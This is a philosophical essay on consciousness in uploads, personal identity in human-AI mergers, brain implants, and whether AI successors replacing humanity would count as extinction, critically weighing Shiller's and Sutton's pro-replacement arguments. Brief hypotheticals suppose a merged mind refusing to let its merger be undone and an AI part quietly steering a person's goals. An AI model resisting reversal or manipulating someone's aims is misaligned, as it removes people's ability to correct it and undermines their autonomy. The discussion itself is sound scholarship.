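Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that a silicon brain with the right organisation would be conscious. "Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that silicon cannot have them and that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. The patient would behave as before throughout but have no experience by the end. The experience must have either vanished all at once or faded during the replacement.

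If experience vanished all at once as chips replaced a person's neurons, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again could switch it off and on, which Chalmers finds bizarre. If it faded gradually, someone halfway through the process would be like Joe, who is watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but sees tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. He is rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks experience probably would not fade at all. He presents the argument as a reason to find the alternatives hard to accept, not as a proof.

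Joe's mistake may be less strange than it sounds. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) discusses a companion argument, in which surgeons switch a patient between neurons and chips and the patient's experience changes without the patient noticing. He argues that if the parts of the brain responsible for introspection receive the same signals as before, it is not absurd for them to miss a real change. Joe could miss a change for the same reason, because chips that copy every signal would also copy the ones that lead him to believe nothing is wrong.

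A sudden loss of conscious experience also can't be ruled out. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn against assuming that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. For example, a light switch under slowly increasing pressure stays put and then flips. Chalmers had answered a similar point by arguing that such systems still pass through intermediate states. But if those states are very brief or cover a very narrow range, a single replacement might skip over them.

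Other critics deny that organisation is what matters. Integrated information theory, defended by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, ties consciousness to a system's physical causes and effects, not to the computation it performs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* points out that this position implies the patient's consciousness would gradually fade, then imagines that he supports the theory himself. After the operation he would still insist that he was conscious and that a system like his could not be. On learning what was in his skull, he would be under pressure to give up one of these claims. This is a problem for the theory but does not refute it, since a machine without experience would argue the same way.

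In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) tie consciousness to living bodies. A living thing continually makes its own parts, including the boundary between it and its surroundings, and they think only something that does this can be a subject of experience. A chip that copies a neuron's signals does nothing to maintain itself. They add that a simulated storm does not make a computer wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, so the storm comparison works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like computing.

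Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that a patient whose neurons were gradually replaced would feel increasingly detached, as if their thoughts were mechanical or foreign, until experience stopped. They cite people with artificial limbs as partial evidence, including one who described "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial limb does not send the nerves the signals a living limb would, whereas Chalmers's chips by definition send the same signals as the neurons they replace. Their proposed test is also flawed, because they say that a patient whose behaviour and reports stayed the same would count against their view, yet they expect behaviour to stay the same while experience fades.

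Schneider's "chip test" has the same problem. She suggests replacing a part of the brain involved in consciousness with a chip and asking patients whether anything is missing. If a patient reported a loss, the chip might have failed to do what the tissue did. If the chip worked perfectly, the patient would report no loss whether or not there had been one. The test could still be useful in practice, because it would identify many bad chips, and repeated failures with otherwise excellent chips would be a warning.

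Chips may also be unable to do everything a neuron does. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this is consistent with Chalmers's principle. Two systems with the same organisation could have the same experiences even if the laws of nature allowed only living cells to have that organisation. Uploading would then fail even if Chalmers were right about consciousness.

### What practitioners expect

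Some people already have to act on an answer to this question. Biostasis is the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that future technology will revive them. One suggested method of revival is to upload the preserved brain, known in the field as whole brain emulation. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners whether the best possible emulation would be a real revival, with continuity of experience.

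| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards thinking it would | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards thinking it would not | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

Of the 22 people who answered McKenzie and colleagues' survey, 73 per cent thought an emulation would be revival and 23 per cent thought it would not. The researchers had invited 46 people, whom they found through their own networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. Several of the researchers run or work for organisations that preserve people. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined a particular customer would. The result is therefore a poor guide to expert opinion in general. McKenzie and colleagues also cite another survey, in which only about half of cryonicists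 thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

Philosophers are more doubtful. In a 2020 survey that McKenzie and colleagues also cite, 40.1 per cent of philosophers thought the teletransporter would kill the traveller and 35.2 per cent thought the traveller would survive. In the same survey, over half called replacing a brain with a digital emulation death, and about a quarter called it survival.

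Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have uploaded gradually and seem unchanged, few will believe that the process killed them. But one of the practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would probably be distressed to learn what it was. An upload's claims about its own survival would therefore depend mostly on what the original person had believed before the scan.

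## What would have to be kept for a merged mind to remain someone

If psychological continuity is enough for survival, or is at least what matters in it, a merged mind could carry a person on even after their brain had stopped contributing much. But the term "continuity" leaves open what the merged mind would have to inherit from them. A mind that inherited only a man's recipes and his taste in music would be slightly continuous with him, but nobody would think he had survived. The "identity kernel" means whatever features a merged mind must keep to count as a continuation of a particular person. There is no established theory of what those features are.

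Six candidates come up repeatedly, and people can lose any one of them while keeping most of the others.

| Candidate | A case of losing it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | A brain infection in 1985 took nearly all of the musician Clive Wearing's past and his ability to retain new events | His musical skill and his love for his wife |
| Values and moral character | Frontotemporal dementia can make a considerate person callous | Often memory, at least early on |
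| Agency | After some brain injuries, people start nothing unless prompted | Memories and beliefs |
| Embodiment | ALS gradually takes away control of the body | Thought and character, in most patients |
| Relationships | A refugee outlives everyone she knew | Everything in her own head |
| A life story | The philosopher Galen Strawson reports no sense of his life as a story | Memories, values and friends |

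In each case most people would say that the same person is still there, which suggests that no single candidate is necessary. But all these people have a living human body, which lets others keep track of who they are whatever happens to their minds. Others couldn't keep track of a mind that ran mostly in a data centre this way, so they would have to judge from its contents whether it was still the same person.

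### What people judge

When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give most weight to moral character. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, whose surgeons replace damaged parts of his brain after a car accident. Depending on the version, he recovers completely or loses his memories, desires, conscience or ability to recognise objects. Participants rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when he recovered and only 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, though that is a severe handicap. It was 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

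In another of their experiments, 209 people judged how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. Moral traits scored 61 per cent on average, personality traits 52 and memories 39. Among memories, losing cherished ones of time with one's parents scored 53 per cent, but losing those of commuting scored 22, well below losing the ability to see colour.

People may answer carelessly about imaginary cases, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses or partners, who were close to someone with a neurodegenerative disease. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, while Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory and ALS mainly affects movement. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient was still the same person underneath. The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal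 dementia, although respondents thought the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally. Across patients, moral change predicted a sense of lost identity far better than anything else (standardised coefficient 0.73). Language loss had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

However, the same respondent supplied both ratings, and a woman who felt she had lost her husband might judge his character more harshly. Memory may also matter more than the main result suggests. Its coefficient was 0.28 among the Alzheimer's patients alone, but with only 114 patients, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

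Psychologists disagree about what such ratings measure. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argued that studies of this kind fail to separate similarity from identity, so participants may have been judging how much someone resembled their earlier self rather than whether they were numerically the same person. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that people are readier to see a cruel man who becomes kind as the same man than a kind man who becomes cruel. Similarity cannot explain this, they argued, because the change is equally large in both directions. They concluded that people treat goodness as a person's essence: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person." Starmans and Bloom answered that nobody thinks a man who turns evil has died. The pill ratings also fit poorly with De Freitas and colleagues'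 view, because curing someone of psychopathy scored 74 per cent, higher than the 64 per cent for taking away their empathy.

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated Jim's story with slight changes and also asked how many people it described, not counting the doctors. They analysed 171 responses.

| Jim after the operation | "Still Jim", 2014 (7 = completely disagree) | "Still Jim", repeat | Counted one person |
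|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| No conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

The ratings followed the earlier pattern, though the gap between losing memories and losing conscience was no longer statistically significant. Yet about nine in ten participants counted one person, and they did so at least as often when Jim had lost his conscience as when he was unchanged. So most people who say the patient is no longer Jim seem to mean that Jim has changed terribly. Urminsky and Bartels point out that someone can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and also mention visiting her today, without feeling inconsistent.

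Even if the participants had meant numerical identity, their ratings would not settle who survives a merger. The ratings are better evidence of what people value in one another. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that the more people expected a change to affect relationships, the more they judged it to threaten identity. Conscience may rank so high because it is what others most need from a person. A man deciding whether to merge may care more about whether he will remember his wife, even though she needs him to stay kind.

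### People with devices in their brains

Some people already consider electronic implants part of themselves. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen people given an experimental implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit in the chest, and a handheld device warned the patient when a seizure was likely. Four of the six felt more confident, and one of those four said of the implant that "it became me". Another patient felt she had lost control and became depressed.

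Two women from the same trial describe opposite reactions in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, an article in *The New Yorker*. One of them, Rita Leggett, had never been able to trust her own mind, because a seizure could come at any time. The implant warned her when one was coming, she took medication, and the seizures stopped. "We became one", she said. In 2013 the company ran out of money, and she had to have the implant removed. In January 2020, after six years without it, she wept when a journalist asked her about it. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), based on interviews with one patient over six years, also reports lasting trauma after removal.

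Hannah Galvin had thought of her seizures as brief steps out of her life and did not want to know more about them. Her implanted device correctly warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She felt as if someone else were in her head and sank into depression. She was relieved when surgeons took the device out.

The device gave both women information but made no choices for them. It became part of Leggett because it let her live as she had always wanted to, while Galvin continued to experience it as an intruder because it conflicted with how she saw herself. Their cases show that a direct connection to the brain does not by itself make a device part of someone, though a handful of interviews cannot show how common either reaction is.

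People also differ in how much of themselves they locate in the body. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, a woman with a degenerative disease who uses a brain-computer interface says she came to see her brain as the most important part of her, because it had kept all its abilities while her body declined. Another user says that using the interface usually just feels like using a tool.

Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send current into the brain, treats Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. According to the *New Yorker* article, a French team reported in 2006 that two years after surgery, 65 per cent of patients' marriages or relationships had broken down, and 64 per cent of patients wanted to leave their careers. One patient felt like an "electronic doll". These figures cannot show that the current changed anyone's personality, because sudden relief from a long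 illness can also upset a marriage that had adapted to it.

Gilbert and others later questioned whether ethicists had enough evidence to say that stimulation causes personality change. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert's group wanted could show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found a general lack of randomised trials. The literature is still mostly opinion. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 works, of which 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar works, ten were interview studies and two reported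 quantitative data.

Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses a definition of personality that includes sensory and motor processes. Under that definition, successfully treating a tremor changes the patient's personality. A kernel defined that broadly would be useless, because almost any change would count as a loss.

### One per cent of a mind

Suppose Ruth merges with an AI, and her memories and values make up 1 per cent of the resulting mind. That is at least ten times the brain's share in Kurzweil's forecast. Whether Ruth is still alive depends on what that 1 per cent does. Hendrycks's measure of connectedness would not capture this, because it measures the information a mind carries, not how the mind uses it.

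The merged mind might keep Ruth's memories and values as a record. It could describe her mother's kitchen and predict how she would have voted. If it deleted the record, it would know less but would want the same things and act the same way. Ruth would be present in it much as Samuel Johnson is present in Boswell's biography. More vivid memories would not help, because a mind that could replay her wedding from the inside would still only be observing her life.

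Alternatively, the other 99 per cent of the mind might propose plans, and her part could veto any that conflicted with her values. This would give her real but limited influence. Even if she rejected 99 plans in every 100, a mind that could draft a thousand plans it liked equally well would still have ten to choose from. The rest of the mind would set the goals, and she could only rule out some ways of pursuing them. If the veto were a fixed test, it would not keep her alive, just as a dead founder's will can stop a charity from selling a building without keeping the founder alive. If a conscious Ruth considered each plan and learned from the results, she would have survived, but as a person inside a larger mind that was not her.

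In the last version, Ruth's values set the goals and the other 99 per cent of the mind works out how to achieve them. This is the only one of the three versions in which the merged mind as a whole could be Ruth living on. Her small share doesn't rule this out. People already have little idea how their brains turn light into a view of a room or thoughts into grammatical sentences, and they don't conclude that someone else is doing it. The rest of the brain is theirs because it serves their aims and has none of its own. If the AI part kept its own aims, the mind would contain two parties, and Ruth would at best be one of them.

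Supplying the merged mind's aims would still not be enough for Ruth to live on. A charity can pursue its founder's aims for centuries after her death, though she can no longer change her mind, and an AI assistant that had learned Ruth's aims could do the same. Ruth's memories and values would have to keep working together, so that she could see what her plans had led to, be reminded of something, and want something different, and the whole mind would then change course. Someone would also have to experience this, which is as uncertain here as for any upload.

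Ruth's goals would also have to remain her own. The other 99 per cent of the merged mind could lead her to want whatever suited it while she appeared to be in charge, much as an AI adviser could by shaping someone's ambitions over ten years.

### Conditions on how the change happens

A merger might meet these conditions at first and fail them later, so people have proposed conditions on the process as well as the result. The most familiar is that the change be slow. This gives a person time to notice what she is losing, but it does not preserve anything by itself, since a slow enough series of operations could turn anyone into a different person, such as Greta Garbo.

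Speed matters more on the narrative view. In the philosopher Marya Schechtman's version, people must be able to explain the story of their lives when asked, and that story must broadly fit the facts. *Losing Meaning* uses deep brain stimulation as its main example of a technology that can cause fast, far-reaching changes, and such changes are hard to fit into any story. But if a merged mind wrote far better than Ruth did, it could produce a convincing account of how her love of solitude had matured into a wish to join a group mind. Her old friends might not be able to tell whether it was true.

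Another proposal is that Ruth must endorse each step. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug is moved by the craving against his will, while one who is glad to be an addict has made the craving his own. By this standard, a new desire would belong to Ruth if she wanted it to guide her. In *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would be readier to see a man changed by brain injury as the same man if he consciously embraced the change.

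A change to someone's mind may itself cause them to endorse it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who became manic when his stimulator was on, and whom doctors then considered incompetent to consent. With it off, he was competent but severely disabled, and in that state he chose to have it on. His choice carries weight because the stimulation was not affecting him when he made it. If he had endorsed the stimulation while manic, his endorsement would have counted for much less, however sincere it was.

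A long merger would eventually leave no unaffected version of the person to consult. Each stage of Ruth would approve the next, but after thirty stages the result might horrify the woman who began. A stricter rule could require people who shared her original values to judge every stage. This would prevent the drift, but also much of what people call growing up, since few teenagers would approve of everything about the adults they become.

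If the merger went wrong, being able to undo it would help Ruth most early on, before much of her life had developed around it. Surgeons could remove Leggett's implant, but they could not return her to the life she had before it, when she did not know what she was missing. If Ruth had been merged for a century, restoring a backup would bring back the woman of a hundred years ago and end whoever had lived since. The merged mind would also have to agree to the restoration, and it might see no reason to.

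### Can anyone consent to it?

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences both teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about. Her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, everyone who has become one recommends it, but the change also altered what they care about. People facing such a choice cannot work out how good the new life would be for them by imagining it, because they lack the experience and will judge the life by different standards once they have it.

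The cases of Leggett and Galvin support Paul's argument. Both volunteered for the same implant, and neither woman's experience would have told the other what to expect. Paul suggests that people may still choose such a life to discover who they will become. That makes sense for parents, who will be there to find out, but it is a weaker reason to merge with an AI, because it is uncertain whether anyone will be there afterward.

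Her argument is compatible with informed consent. Ruth cannot know what it would be like to think with the merged mind, but she can find out whether her values would govern it, who could alter them and whether she could leave. She can also refuse to become a stored record without knowing what being one is like.

Consent given at the start may also lose its authority. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) consider patients who agree before surgery that researchers may later remove an implant, but then come to experience it as part of themselves. They argue that the original consent, even if valid, should not settle whether the implant is removed, and point out that in medicine a competent patient's present wishes normally outweigh earlier instructions. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals and to let participants leave a study without losing the device.

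That rule assumes that the patient who refuses now is the same person who gave the instructions. Suppose Ruth asked for the merger to be undone if her values ever stopped controlling the merged mind. If that happened, the merged mind would probably refuse because her values no longer controlled it. Her earlier instructions should therefore count for more than they would in a hospital, and someone outside the merged mind would need the power to carry them out. Even then, carrying them out might end a conscious being with interests of its own, so checks on whether her values are still in control should start early and happen often.

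### Room to grow

Fixing the kernel for good would be the simplest protection against drift, but it would also rule out changes of heart. If Ruth merged at thirty, the mind would keep a thirty-year-old's values for thousands of years, however much it learned. She could never come to regret a prejudice or forgive her father. People also don't think that staying the same person requires a fixed kernel. Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that whether a change threatens people's sense of their own continuity depends partly on whether it fits how they expect to develop.

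It would be better to protect the way Ruth's values change than the values themselves. She would have grown if she lost her faith because of what she saw as a nurse, but not if a software update removed it overnight, even if she ended up with the same beliefs. On this view, the kernel is her ability to revise her goals through her own experience and reasoning, starting from the memories and values she has.

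The drawback is that nothing in particular is guaranteed to last. After ten thousand years of honest reflection, the mind might share none of Ruth's opinions and remember almost nothing of her life. She would not have died at any stage, but she might have little more reason to look forward to that mind's life than to a remote descendant's. She could slow this down by fixing a few commitments in advance, as people do when they marry. But the commitments easiest to justify fixing, such as honesty and kindness, also do the least to distinguish her from other people.

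## When humanity continues and when it is replaced

Humanity has always continued through its descendants, although having descendants does not keep a person alive. Everyone who was alive in 1900 is dead, yet nobody thinks other minds have replaced humanity since then. Humanity's survival therefore can't require particular people to survive, so it must depend on some relation between earlier and later generations. It is much less clear what that relation has to be if the later generations are machines, or people altered beyond recognition.

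### What counts as extinction

*AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of human extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out permanently. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

An asteroid that killed everyone would cause both terminal and final extinction. If an AI built to make paperclips killed everyone and went on making paperclips, the extinction would be terminal but not final, because the AI would be a successor. It would also be normative, at least for anyone who thinks a successor should care about more than paperclips. If happy, genetically altered posthumans took over the world as ordinary people had fewer and fewer children, the extinction would be only terminal. A species can also end by turning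 into another. Torres calls this phyletic extinction in *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* There might then be no last human, just as there was no last speaker of Latin before people spoke Italian.

Several writers on existential risk define humanity so broadly that our species could die out without this counting as human extinction. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". She adds that the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that people gave rise to. As Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself count as humanity under Bostrom's definition, so humanity would not be extinct. Bostrom need not welcome that outcome, because he counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential,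 as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe.

People can therefore agree that human extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether the species should survive. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, and traced disputes about existential risk mainly to differences in forecasts and beliefs about causes. Across all topics, though, speakers left unstated about 40 per cent of the definitions they relied on, so some people who appear to share values may be using the same word to mean different things.

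In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres defines "pro-extinctionism" as wanting successors to replace humanity, and "extinction neutralism" as not minding whether humanity survives once they arrive. Torres argues that the two would have the same result in practice, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources people live on. That follows only if posthumans cared little about people and always wanted more resources. Ord, one of Torres's examples, thinks that keeping humanity as it is forever could squander its potential, but someone can believe this and still want unaltered people to keep a place in the world.

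It also matters whether extinction is bad because of how people die out or because humanity no longer exists afterwards. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, illustrates this with Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a far larger one between the two wars, because the second would also prevent all future people and everything they might have achieved. Torres mostly sides with those who think extinction is bad only to the extent that it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. On that view, nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children, so Torres's main objection to replacement must concern how it happens. People who agree with Parfit must also ask whether the successors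 would make up for what was lost.

### Who would be an heir

The human species could survive without humanity continuing in every sense that people care about. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. The victims would still be *Homo sapiens*, but they would have no complex language, art or science. She takes another case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which the species survives but each generation starts from nothing, without knowing that earlier ones existed.

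If the species can survive without humanity, the reverse might also be possible. A later population could count as humanity's heir if it included some of the same people, descended from people through an unbroken chain of causes (as children descend from parents), or inherited their values and culture, or if the people it succeeded had agreed to the succession.

| Case | Same people? | Descent? | Values and culture? | Consent? | *Homo sapiens* |
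|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to upload over three centuries | Yes, if uploads are the people scanned | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless competition forced the choice | Ends |
| AIs learn from human writing after the last human dies | No | Only through what people made | On record, perhaps in practice | None, but no one was pushed aside | Has already ended |
| A small, protected human remnant | At first | Yes | In part | Depends on how it came about | Survives |
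| Descendants enhanced until they share none of our values | Possibly a few | Yes | No | At each step | Probably ends |

Suppose people upload one by one over three hundred years until no biological humans are left. If the uploads are the same people who were scanned, the species is extinct, but its last members are still alive and nobody has been replaced. If each upload is a conscious duplicate of someone who died, the people are gone but their projects and friendships carry on, and humanity has passed to a new generation sooner than it needed to. If the uploads have no experiences, this is normative extinction, and people might not notice it even over three centuries, because the uploads would all report feeling fine.

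Finneron-Burns would conclude that humanity had ended in every version, because she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. That conclusion is hard to accept if everyone survives, even though people who left their bodies might have lost something important.

Suppose a pandemic kills everyone, and automated data centres go on to train AIs on what people wrote. The AIs owe their existence to people and know more human history than any human did. But this knowledge alone would not make them a continuation of humanity, just as reading the letters of Hittite kings does not make scholars Hittites. A civilisation can store the values of an earlier one without living by them, as a merged mind can with a person's values. Human writing also contains the opinions of both slave-owners and abolitionists, so AIs that had learned from all of it would still have to choose which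 values to live by. They would have a good claim to be humanity's heirs if they took up the arguments people had left unfinished and went on revising their values for reasons people could have recognised. They would have inherited by default, without human agreement but also without displacing anyone.

In the third case, ten thousand people live on an island while AIs run the rest of the solar system. Torres cites estimates of between 150 and 40,000 for the smallest population that can sustain itself, so the islanders may be too few for the species to survive. Finneron-Burns doubts that a couple of survivors who could barely feed themselves would amount to humanity, and Bostrom counts a tiny population living in misery as an existential catastrophe. But the islanders might be healthy, well educated and composing symphonies. Humanity would then continue, though it would have lost its dominant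 position to AIs.

The enhanced descendants are connected to people alive today by an unbroken series of voluntary steps. But if they enjoyed cruelty and cared nothing for their own children, their descent from us would be little comfort. Dwarkesh Patel made the same point about ordinary people when he interviewed the computer scientist Richard Sutton on his podcast. He said that Nazis were human, yet anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing power to them.

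A complete change of values need not be a disaster, though. A bishop in the year 1000 would have been appalled by much of what his descendants believe today, but most of them think they have learned something since his time. As with a single person, it matters whether the later values developed from the earlier ones through experience and argument or resulted from competition or a faulty update.

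Whether a population is humanity's heir seems to depend mainly on whether it descends from humans and inherited their values. Aliens who happened to share all our values would be kindred spirits but not heirs, because they would not have got those values from us. Humanity's consent does not make a successor an heir, but a successor that took humanity's place without consent would have stolen the inheritance. An heir can also be a bad one, so even if AIs are humanity's descendants, it does not follow that people should let AIs replace them.

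### The case for making way

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for better minds. His reasoning has six steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble their own in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out the faults of human nature, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
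3. Artificial lives could therefore be much better than human ones while using fewer resources.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually at little cost to anyone alive.
6. People should therefore let humanity die out and leave its resources to artificial minds.

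Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of replacement. Each generation could instead be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to take part or may stop others from having children.

Shiller defends the principle about future generations by comparing it with one that few people would reject, that it is wrong to do great damage to later generations for a slight benefit. Heavy pollution affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The people who live with the pollution would not otherwise have existed, so it has not made any of them worse off, yet polluting is still wrong. The wrong must lie in choosing a worse future over a better one. Shiller sees no good reason to judge people differently when they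 pass up a future much better than the one they were heading for.

He also answers the view that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Designers could give artificial minds the right amount of both, he argues, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. Improving humans would probably be harder than starting afresh, and improved humans would still need farmland. If humans matter because they add variety to the world, artificial minds could add more, and a token human population could remain.

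The reasoning has implications that most of its admirers would not want to accept. In a footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis that he finds about as plausible, that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and replace it with artificial creatures. The same reasoning implies that the artificial minds should die out once they could design better ones, and that no population would have good reason to stay for long.

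People readily accept that they should leave a better world to future generations, but they usually mean their own descendants. Shiller applies this principle to artificial minds and calls them "progeny", which assumes that they would be heirs. If the principle covered any happier population, people would have the same reason to make way for happier aliens. Shiller might accept that, but this idea is much less familiar than leaving one's grandchildren a stable climate.

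He concedes that readers could treat the argument as evidence against its own assumptions. They might doubt that people can create or recognise artificial minds, believe that something about humans is irreplaceable, or think that people owe little to future generations.

### Inevitable or good?

Other advocates start from the claim that succession will happen anyway. Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave Patel four reasons to expect it: no government or consensus rules the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable, but granted that it could turn out well or badly.

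This conclusion is broader than it sounds, because a world run by augmented humans might have no artificial successors. Sutton's reasons for it are also weaker than he suggests. Governments have agreed to limit some technologies without a world government, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though AI is far more valuable to whoever has it. The most intelligent people also rarely rule, although a superintelligence would be much further ahead of people than any person is ahead of another.

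Predicting that AI will replace humanity does not give people a reason to want it. *Call for Abstracts* (Torres, 2025) defines Silicon Valley's pro-extinctionism as the view that AI or some other posthuman *ought* to replace the species. Someone who only expects this to happen does not hold that view. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and infers that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He made the same inference in September 2025, according to *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025). But death is also inevitable, and doctors do not conclude that they should embrace it. If succession were certain, trying to prevent it would be pointless, but influencing which successors came would be all the more important.

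Sutton has other reasons for his enthusiasm. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life produces designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. This step may be momentous, but it could still be terrible for those who live through it. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, which is a reason to want change but not to accept every change.

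His moral argument is more serious. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that people should not resist the rise of AI. Enslaving a being with interests like a person's would be wrong. But people could avoid that wrong without being replaced, either by not making such beings or by sharing the world with them.

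Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring or as something alien, and that any change should be voluntary. Voluntary change is hard to reconcile with inevitable succession, which would happen whatever people wanted and be imposed on those who refused.

Daniel Faggella approves of a successor to humanity only conditionally. His podcast interview *Richard Sutton* belongs to a series on how people should define and create a "worthy successor". This position is easier to defend than welcoming any successor, but someone would have to decide what makes a successor worthy and check that it qualified before it took over. Elsewhere Faggella has written of a kind of being "that is above man as man is above rodents", a comparison that offers little reassurance about how such a being would treat humans.

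### Would the successors have experiences?

If artificial minds cannot have experiences, nobody would benefit from Shiller's utopia. He thinks minds that behaved as people do, through similar processes, would probably be conscious, but as with uploads, nobody knows how to check whether they are.

This doubt weakens his case less than it seems to. Suppose the successors have only a 30 per cent chance of being conscious, but their lives would be ten times as good as human ones if they were. Someone maximising expected well-being would still choose replacement, because its expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1 for humanity.

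Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious is a much better reason to wait. If the future could last a million years, a century of research would take up 0.01 per cent of it. Replacing humanity with machines that felt nothing would waste the rest, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Even someone who accepts Shiller's whole moral argument therefore has reason to oppose replacement until people understand consciousness far better.

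### The people already here

Shiller's principle applies only if replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from existing people, and his ban on force makes extinction very hard to bring about. Suppose 99 per cent of people agree to have no children. The other 1 per cent, about 80 million people, keep having them, and their numbers grow by 1 per cent a year. In about 460 years there would be eight billion people again. Humanity would die out only if every group agreed and all their descendants went on agreeing, or if somebody forced the rest to stop having children. Keeping a token population from growing would also mean limiting its births or its access to land.

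Agreeing to die out might make life worse for those who agreed. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that what people do matters to them partly because they expect others to live after them. A researcher looking for a cure for cancer, or a mason restoring a cathedral, would have less reason to continue if humanity were about to end. Torres reports that Scheffler, like Ernest Partridge and Jonathan Schell before him, expected the prospect of extinction to leave many people despondent.

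Shiller's last humans would at least have AIs for company. If they thought of the AIs as heirs, the researcher might happily leave her results to them, or turn to problems that mattered to both humans and AIs. If they did not, living among their replacements could make things worse. How bad replacement would be therefore depends heavily on whether people already regard the successors as their own, and Shiller's argument gives them no reason to do so.

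### The charge of speciesism

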